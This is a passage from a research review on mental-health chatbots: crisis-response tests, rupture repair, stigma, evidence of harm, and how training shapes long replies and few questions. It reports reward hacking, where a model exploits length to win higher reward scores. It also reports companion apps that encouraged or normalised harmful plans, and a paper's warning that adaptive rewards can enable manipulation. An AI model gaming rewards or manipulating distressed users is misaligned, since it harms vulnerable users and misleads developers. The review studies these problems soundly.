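GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did best, averaging 2.1 and 1.4 flags per conversation, but nearly half of their conversations (48.3% and 46.7%) contained at least one. Grok 4.3 averaged 12 flags, and the companion apps (Replika and three Character.AI characters) averaged between 12 and 17.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell between these and the two best models. One of the Character.AI characters was labelled a "Therapist", so that kind of label is no sign of safer replies. With clients who had a plan, the companion apps more often encouraged harmful action or made it seem normal.

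Liao and colleagues had six experts check the definitions of the flags, but not whether the judge applied them correctly. For turn-taking, the bigger limitation is that none of the nine flags covers long replies or advice given too early. A chatbot could write 400 words of sensible advice in every turn, never ask about a suicide plan, and receive no flag. The researchers acknowledge that a conversation without flags does not necessarily contain adequate crisis support.

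### Conversations under strain

Most difficult moments in therapy are not emergencies. A client may say that the exercises are pointless, agree to everything without meaning it, or start answering in single words. Therapists call these strains in the therapeutic alliance ruptures, and regard them as inevitable and often useful. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that therapy tends to have better outcomes and fewer dropouts when client and therapist repair a rupture.

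Lee and colleagues wrote 21 short chatbot conversations that each contained one or two ruptures, based on an established manual for rating them. ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 then identified the rupture, chose one of the manual's ten repair strategies, and wrote the chatbot's next reply. Twenty-two clinicians and trainees each worked through seven of the conversations. They named the rupture, said how they would respond, and rated the three models' replies from 1 (not at all effective) to 5 (most effective).

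The models were better than the clinicians at naming the rupture. All three chose the right category from six broad options every time, while the clinicians matched the official answer in 73% of cases. This difference reflects the task more than clinical skill, because the models had the manual's definitions in their prompt and matched them to the client's words, while the clinicians kept asking about what the text left out. One pointed out that a client's short answers might signal withdrawal, or might just be how that client always writes.

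The three models' replies got an average rating of 2.99, with no reliable difference between models. The clinicians' most common criticism was that the models acknowledged the problem and then moved to solutions too quickly. One said that this leaves no opportunity to name what the user is experiencing. In another conversation, the client wanted to give more background while the chatbot was still pressing for a commitment to do something twice a week. The clinicians said they would instead acknowledge the client's complaint, ask an open question about it, perhaps explain the reason for an exercise, and only then agree on a change with the client.

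Complaints about premature problem-solving therefore continued after the chatbots of 2024. These models came out in late 2025 and 2026, and they were responding to conversations in which the client had already shown that something was wrong. But the task may have encouraged haste, because each model had to choose one strategy and write one reply, whereas the clinicians could describe a sequence of steps. One of the ten strategies, changing the task or goal of the therapy, comes close to offering a solution, and Gemini chose it in 11 of the 21 conversations.

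The rating is also hard to interpret because nobody rated clinician-written replies for comparison. The clinicians knew they were rating an AI's replies, and the couples study by Hatch and colleagues showed that readers tend to mark a reply down when they know it comes from an AI.

Several clinicians said the replies were a reasonable first move and neither worsened the strain nor seemed risky. So the study is good evidence that clinicians find the models' pacing poor, but not that the pacing is dangerous. It could become dangerous if a client who feels hurried stops talking before mentioning suicidal thoughts. The study couldn't test this because each scripted conversation ended with the model's reply.

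### Ordinary worries treated as symptoms

A helper who doesn't ask enough may also see illness where there is none. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models short descriptions of people, most of whom had signs of a condition such as depression or schizophrenia. One description, a control, was of a man who sometimes feels worried or a little sad, or has trouble sleeping, but enjoys company and mostly gets along with his family. The models wrote out their reasoning and then answered multiple-choice questions about each person, such as whether they would be willing to have that person marry into the family.

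Earlier research that looked only at the chosen answers had found no cause for concern in the control, a man with ordinary difficulties. But in their reasoning, most of the models that Sankar and colleagues examined tended to describe those difficulties as signs of mental illness. One model was "probably willing" to accept him into the family, but only after noting his "emotional struggles" and recommending caution. The models described his difficulties this way more when the prompt told them to act as an expert therapist, which is how many developers set up mental-health chatbots.

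Sankar and colleagues think the models treat such descriptions as problems to solve, when it might be better to ask a question or say that the experience is normal. That fits what clinicians say about premature problem-solving, but the study can't confirm it. A multiple-choice question gives the model no chance to ask anything, and there was no client to answer. Some questions also encourage a diagnosis, such as one about how likely the person is to have a mental illness.

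Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the control, with 18 problematic passages against 40 to 58 for the other models in the main comparison. But Claude Opus 4.5 also labelled the passages. Its labels agreed well with human labels on 100 examples, though they could still miss problems typical of its own responses. BetterHelp, which conducted and funded the research, sells therapy with human therapists and so has some interest in finding shortcomings in the models.

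Scholich and colleagues recorded something similar in an actual reply. After two messages from the second client, Replika wrote that what the client described sounded like "symptoms of social anxiety". About half the therapists liked this because it described symptoms and told the client that they are common. The other half thought it sounded like a diagnosis. ChatGPT used the same label, and one therapist imagined the client wondering how the chatbot could know. A few questions about when the anxiety occurs and how long it has lasted would have given the label a better basis.

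Chatbots can miss a crisis or treat ordinary sadness as an illness. Telling a model to be more cautious with everyone may reduce the first error but increase the second. Asking more questions could help with both, as long as the model uses the answers.

### How often chatbots cause harm

The tests above count bad replies but don't measure whether users were harmed. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of such harm in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. They screened 3,137 articles and included 119, of which 29 were empirical studies of chatbots as mental-health support. Of those 29, 18 tested models on invented or prepared cases, and only two examined conversations between patients and chatbots.

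Diel and colleagues conclude that chatbots can respond inappropriately in high-risk situations, but that nobody has measured how much harm this does. Some users may act on a bad reply, while others may ignore it. No study in this group had examined whether inappropriate replies worsen users' mental health, and the group's one survey suggested that regular users seldom come across harmful content. Several lawsuits and press reports link chatbots to suicides, but these individual cases can't establish how common such harm is or whether the person would have died anyway.

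Even a low rate of harmful replies could matter because so many people use chatbots. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that more than a million ChatGPT users, about 0.15%, showed signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. As an illustration, if a million people in crisis each received one reply, and 0.35% of the replies were harmful (GPT-5-nano's rate for messages about suicide), 3,500 people would get a harmful one. We don't know how many of them would come to harm, or how many others a good reply would help when no counsellor was available.

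There is even less evidence on turn-taking, because the research in the review doesn't distinguish harm caused by long replies or early advice from harm caused by false information, flattery or dangerous instructions. A chatbot's timing could contribute to some of these cases, but it is not possible to say how many.

### Guidance and regulation

Official bodies have so far mostly addressed whether chatbots should do this work and how safe they must be. According to Diel and colleagues, the American Psychological Association and the World Health Organization have warned about using these chatbots for mental health, several US states have restricted such use by law, and an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration has said that mental-health applications built on language models ought to be safe. Scholich and colleagues report that the American Psychological Association also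 wrote to the Federal Trade Commission about chatbots that present themselves as therapists, which is a matter of disclosure. Neither paper mentions a rule about how a chatbot should converse, such as asking before advising or keeping replies short in a crisis, though the laws and statements may go into more detail. People do have such guidance in Mental Health First Aid, a training programme that sets out steps for helping someone in crisis. Liao and colleagues used these steps to organise the protective behaviours in their test, which include listening without judgment as well as referral. A regulator could use such a list to assess how a chatbot conducts a conversation, but would have to add reply length and the timing of advice.

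## Why models write long replies, and attempts to change them

A language model's habit of answering a worried message with, say, 150 words and five tips comes from its training and the developer's instructions, so developers can change it if they know what causes it. Researchers have mostly looked at how people and models score replies during training, and at the dialogues that specialised counselling models learn from. Several teams have also tried to change the habit, and their results help to test these explanations.

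### Longer answers get higher scores

Developers typically train an assistant in stages. The model first learns to continue text from a vast collection of writing, then learns from example replies (supervised fine-tuning). Next, in preference training, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Usually a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring replies, and the developers adjust the assistant to get higher scores. If people tend to pick the longer reply, the reward model can learn to give longer replies higher scores, and the assistant then learns to write more.

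There is strong evidence that preference training made older models write longer replies. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal et al. (2023) found that most of the rise in reward during training came from longer replies. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that preference training normally brings. They traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which easily learn from the data to favor longer replies.

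Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the job better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form, and adds that people often find complex answers hard to evaluate. However, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that a thorough answer with supporting evidence often deserves a higher rating than a brief, vague one. This is a weaker reason to prefer length in counselling, where a thorough reply may leave the client with less to say.

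Newer reward models don't all favour length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a correct answer of ordinary length (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length, and a wordy correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is ordinary or wordy. All five failed this test. The oldest design favoured wordy answers, but several newer models penalised them, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

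Fein and colleagues were able to reduce the bias in either direction. They calculated the average difference between a reward model's internal activity on wordy and concise answers, then removed that component before the model scored an answer. Accuracy on answers of ordinary length did not fall.

The length explanation therefore fits the assistants of 2023 better than those of 2026. The four 2025 models that Fonseca and colleagues tested still wrote hundreds of words per turn. Commercial chatbots may use different reward models from the five reward models tested, and a reward model that penalises wordy maths may still reward a wordy answer to someone in distress.

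Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to choose the better reply, which could keep replies long. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) found in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did. That result is old, but the judges in Qi's 2026 study still gave brief listening replies low marks for quality. Training on such marks would probably discourage an assistant from replying with just "That sounds hard." This is a plausible cause of long replies, though neither study tested whether a judge's bias carries over to a finished chatbot.

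### One reply at a time

A preference for length can't explain why models ask so few questions, because a long reply has room for one. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that the cause is how replies are rated. Raters normally read the conversation so far and rank possible next replies without seeing how the conversation would continue after each one. A clarifying question helps only after the user answers it, so raters tend to rank it below an answer that looks complete, even if that answer guesses what the user meant.

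Suppose five people send a chatbot the same message about a sister who has stopped answering their calls. Two of them insulted her, one refused to lend her money, one told her to leave a violent partner, and one made a harmless remark to a sister who is now travelling. The chatbot can send a list of five tips, starting with an apology, or ask, "What happened the last time you two spoke?" A rater who sees only the opening message and these two replies will probably choose the list, because it offers sympathy and things to try. But a person who gets the list can easily reply, "Thanks. I'll think about writing to her", without saying what happened.

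Zhang and colleagues would score the replies later in the conversation, after each of the five people has answered the question and the chatbot has replied again. The score is the share of people who end up with what they needed. If we count only the advice about the sister, the list scores 0.4, because the apology suits two of the five. The question could score 1.0 if the chatbot uses the answers well, so the ranking of the two replies reverses when the scoring includes what happens next.

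In counselling, somebody would still have to decide what each client needed. Zhang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using simulated users and ambiguous factual questions with known answers. On these questions, models trained on the later scores did 4 to 5% better at giving different users the answers they wanted. They also became slightly better at judging when a question was worth asking, partly because the scoring favoured a direct answer whenever answering and asking tied. Zhang and colleagues suggest why existing assistants ask so few questions, but they call this explanation speculation.

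*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence from emotional-support chats between crowdworkers. GPT-3.5 wrote the supporter's next turn at each point in 100 chats. It asked a follow-up question in 10.8% of its turns, compared with 27.9% for the human supporters. Bare acknowledgements such as "I understand" made up 1.1% of its turns, compared with 12.9% of the human supporters' turns.

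To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at ten points during each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect on whether the model asked follow-up questions or gave acknowledgements at the same moments as the human supporters. During preference training, this agreement declined steadily (correlations of −0.70 to −0.89 with the amount of training). Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of turns. Acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%, but more often came at the wrong moments.

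A likely reason is that questions were less common in the preferred replies, appearing in 13.8% of the replies marked as better and 18.4% of those marked as worse. A language model made these judgments, but other models trained on human preferences showed a similar decline, so automatic judges can't be the whole explanation.

This is the best evidence that preference training itself discourages questions in supportive conversation, although it comes from small models and is three years old. It doesn't prove that raters mark questions down because they judge one reply at a time. Some might do so even after reading the conversation that followed, just as some caregivers in the problem-solving trial wanted advice sooner.

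### Counselling dialogues written by models

Counselling data has little influence on general-purpose chatbots, but specialised ones often learn from dialogues that another model wrote. According to *DiaCBT*, the dialogues in earlier datasets of this kind tend to solve every problem in a single session with one CBT technique. A model trained on them would learn to rush towards a solution.

In *Fine-Tuning Open-Weight Language Models to Deliver Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, Tahir (2024) used a large model to write 58 courses of CBT, each with 20 sessions. Tahir trained three small models on these courses (versions of Mistral, Qwen and Llama with 7 or 8 billion parameters), then ran sessions between each model and five simulated patients. For comparison, Tahir also tested the standard versions of the same models with the same prompts.

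The trained models gave shorter replies and took turns more naturally, while the standard models often produced numbered or bulleted lists that sometimes overwhelmed the patient. Tahir observed this in the transcripts but did not count words. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored the sessions out of 110 on an adapted Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, and the trained models averaged 11.3 points more than the standard ones. Guided discovery was among the skills that improved most.

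The trained models still introduced cognitive restructuring earlier in therapy than a clinician might, and they explored the patients' symptoms and lives only superficially. Tahir thinks these faults probably come from the synthetic sessions. A model can therefore learn to write short replies and still give solutions too early, so reply length and the timing of advice need separate remedies.

The trained models also got noticeably worse as a conversation approached 4,000 tokens (word fragments), or about 3,000 English words. The real CBT sessions that the DiaCBT team collected were longer, averaging nearly 6,800 tokens. Tahir suggests that the small models handle long conversations poorly and that the training data contained no long examples. The simulated patients were also unusually insightful and rarely resisted, so real sessions could expose further problems.

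DiaCBT tried to improve the data by using excerpts from real CBT sessions as examples for the model that wrote the dialogues, spreading each case over five sessions, and discarding about 27% of the resulting segments after checking them. The model trained on these dialogues wrote turns about half as long as the standard model's and asked twice as many questions per conversation.

The paper's other figures show how the conversations changed (lengths are apparently in words):

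| Measure | Standard model | Model trained on DiaCBT |
|---|---|---|
| Model's turns per conversation | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| Length of a model turn | 61.2 | 31.1 |
| Length of a client turn | 46.7 | 49.4 |
| Talk-to-listen ratio (calculated from the lengths) | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Questions per model turn (calculated) | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| In-depth questions per model turn (calculated) | 0.41 | 0.61 |

The trained model wrote nearly as much in total as the standard one (multiplying turns by length gives about 375 and 411, respectively), but it spread its words over more turns, which gave the simulated client more chances to speak. A larger share of its questions also invited the client to elaborate.

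The trained model's score for guided discovery rose from 4.0 to 5.0 out of 6, while its score for interpersonal skill fell from 5.7 to 5.4. Clients' negative feelings fell slightly less than with the standard model. Training data affect how a counselling model takes turns, but these results don't show that the new pattern helped clients more in every respect.

### Instructions to ask more or write less

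If training makes models ask too few questions, the simplest remedy is to tell them to ask more. Shaikh and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to ask follow-up and clarifying questions and to acknowledge the other person's feelings. Follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of its turns, which was 1.5 times the rate among the human supporters.

Its timing improved less. Agreement with the supporters about when to ask a follow-up question rose from 0.12 to 0.26 (1 would be perfect). Shaikh and colleagues call the prompt's gains minimal, which seems harsh for follow-up questions, since two humans agreed at only 0.36. But agreement on acknowledgements barely changed, and the timing of clarifying questions still matched the humans' no better than chance.

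A person who gets a question in almost every other turn may feel interrogated. Shaikh and colleagues also warn that many questions can invade people's privacy by leading them to disclose sensitive information. A counsellor can decide that a detail isn't worth asking about, but a model following a general instruction to ask more questions has no such limit.

A limit on reply length has a similar weakness. When Baldo and colleagues limited models to two sentences, the replies consisted mostly of questions. A cap prevents a model from giving five tips, but it doesn't help the model choose the question, reflection or simple "I see" that the client needs. In a crisis, a rigid cap could leave no room for a crisis line's phone number.

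### Choosing a move before writing

Baldo and colleagues tested a way to supply some of that judgement without further training. They gave the model their ten therapeutic moves as tools, which it could call the way current models call a search engine or a calculator during a task. An eleventh tool covered turns that fit none of the ten moves. The model had to call at least one tool before it wrote anything to the client. With the client whose sister has stopped answering, for example, it might call the reflection tool and then write, "You keep going back to that last conversation."

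The researchers compared three versions of each model on the same real sessions. The first got no description of the moves, the second got full descriptions in its prompt but could write straight away, and the third got the moves as tools. They measured how far each version's mix of moves was from the therapists' by averaging the percentage-point differences across all moves.

| Model | No moves | Moves listed in the prompt | Moves as tools |
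|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.49 | 9.17 | 7.53 |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.75 | 4.59 | 2.84 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 9.26 | 8.07 | 2.18 |
| Average | 7.83 | 7.28 | 4.18 |

Listing the moves in the prompt did little to narrow the average gap, but the tools nearly halved it. GPT 5.6 Terra changed most, with its gap falling to less than a quarter of its original size, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed least. Across the three models, the share of turns with an inquiry fell from 64.4% to 44.1%, and the share with a reflection doubled from 18.2% to 36.4%. Therapists used inquiries in 27.4% of turns and reflections in 56.6%.

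A model can have the right mix of moves overall and still make the wrong one at a given moment, so the researchers also checked individual turns. They let each model try every turn four times and counted a success if at least one try matched the human therapist's move. With the tools, the success rate rose from 55% to 63% when at least three of the five psychologists had to agree on what the therapist's move was, and from 66% to 73% when one psychologist's label was enough. The paper reports an overall gain of 7 to 9 percentage points.

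A user gets only one reply, so a success rate over four tries makes all the versions look better than they would in use. The gain is still real, because the tools helped at every number of tries the researchers tested.

The reason the tools worked so much better than the prompt is less certain. Having to commit to a move may stop a model from asking its usual question. But each tool call also returns a short response, which could act as a reminder just before the model writes. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. It does show that, under the same two-sentence limit, the models could reflect much more than they normally did, so the limit can't be the only reason for their constant questions.

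The tools had much less effect when the models led sessions with simulated clients, which is closer to how people use chatbots. Inquiry fell from 46.0% to 43.2% of turns, while reflection rose from 44.8% to 49.4% and suggestions from 6.7% to 7.1%. Skill-building reached only 1.9%, and interpretation did not change. Choosing a move each time seems to help a model follow a therapist's plan more than it helps the model make its own.

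Other teams also separate the decision from the wording. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) divides a counselling agent into a "Thinker", which learns to choose a strategy, and a "Presenter", which writes the reply. The agent is designed for clients who resist, for whom the best next sentence depends on a longer plan. Herbener and colleagues' CBT chatbot also made part of the decision outside the model that wrote the replies, using a timekeeper to set its pace.

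### Rewards for what happens later

If judging single replies is part of the problem, training on what happens later in the conversation should help. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested this on writing, coding and maths. For each possible reply, a simulated user continued the conversation for a few turns. The reward combined task success with a judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for the number of tokens.

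The trained model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, used about 2,000 tokens per conversation on the writing task, down from 2,490. Its interactivity score doubled from 46 to 92. A version that was only prompted to ask questions scored 62 and sometimes asked them unnecessarily. In a separate study, 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time.

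Shorter conversations are expected when the reward penalises length. But Wu and colleagues also trained a version using the same reward components to score only the immediate reply, and it did worse on the writing task in quality, length and interactivity. This comparison is good evidence that single-reply rewards cause some of the problem.

The same reward would need changes before anyone used it in counselling. Its length penalty counts both the user's messages and the model's replies. That makes sense when the user wants a finished document, but it would penalise a counselling model whenever a client told a longer story.

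Two recent methods apply the idea to emotional support. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores each turn both for its immediate effect on a simulated user and for the progress that follows. On a test of long supportive conversations, this training raised Qwen3-32B's result from 68.9 to 84.2, while training with one score for the whole conversation raised it only to 73.6. A single score can show that a conversation went well, but not which turns helped.

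*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rewards comfort and guidance separately, and changes the balance as the conversation goes on. The simulated users are most open to guidance when moderately aroused, and less so when very upset or very flat. Each user has a curve that sets the weight on guidance, between 0 and 1, according to their current arousal, and comfort gets the rest. The training method then measures how much a reply improved the user's emotional state and thinking over up to three turns.

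Suppose the client with the silent sister is very upset, and her curve gives guidance a weight of 0.2 and comfort 0.8. A reflection improves her emotional state by 10 points and her thinking by 2, so it earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. A suggestion does the reverse and earns 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6. Once she is calmer and the weights have swapped, the same suggestion would earn 8.4 and the reflection 3.6. (If a reply helps one side and harms the other, the method weights both equally, so that a gain in the favoured area can't hide the harm.)

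With this training, the average of the two improvement scores rose from 58.9 to 79.1, compared with 66.9 for the best method that rewarded only emotional improvement. In a separate rating of the replies themselves, the two methods scored almost the same, at 2.74 and 2.70 out of 5.

Bo and colleagues built the simulator on the assumption that very upset people don't take in guidance, and the main scores come from the same simulator. The gains therefore show that a model can learn to delay guidance when the reward requires it, but not that real clients benefit from the delay. The scores also don't measure reply length, so a model could comfort first and still write too much.

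*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach, with scoring rules that change from turn to turn, and reports better results on three tests, as judged by three LLMs. It also warns that such rewards can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive. A model that learns when a client is most receptive to advice can also give bad advice at that moment. The paper recommends watching for manipulation and over-reliance.

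### Pauses in spoken conversation

These remedies are all for text chat. A voice assistant also has to decide when the user has finished speaking. Because gaps in ordinary talk are so short, an assistant that waits much longer seems slow. But Knol and colleagues' patient was silent for nearly 12 seconds before she said that she was sad, and an assistant built for quick answers would have spoken before she did.

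A fixed longer wait would not solve this, because twelve seconds of silence after "What time does the clinic open?" would seem like a fault, and some of the patients in Fenner's recordings were waiting for the therapist to help them. A voice assistant would need to decide how long to wait as well as what to say, using cues such as a dropping voice or an unfinished sentence. It could choose "wait" the way Baldo and colleagues' models chose a move, although those models have no tool for waiting.

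Speech restores one check on long replies, because a user can interrupt a list of five tips after the first. An assistant that stops at once lets the user take the next turn, as a human speaker normally would. It then has to track how much of its reply the user heard, or it may later refer to a suggestion it never finished. But a distressed or polite client may listen to all five tips, so short turns are still necessary even when users can interrupt.
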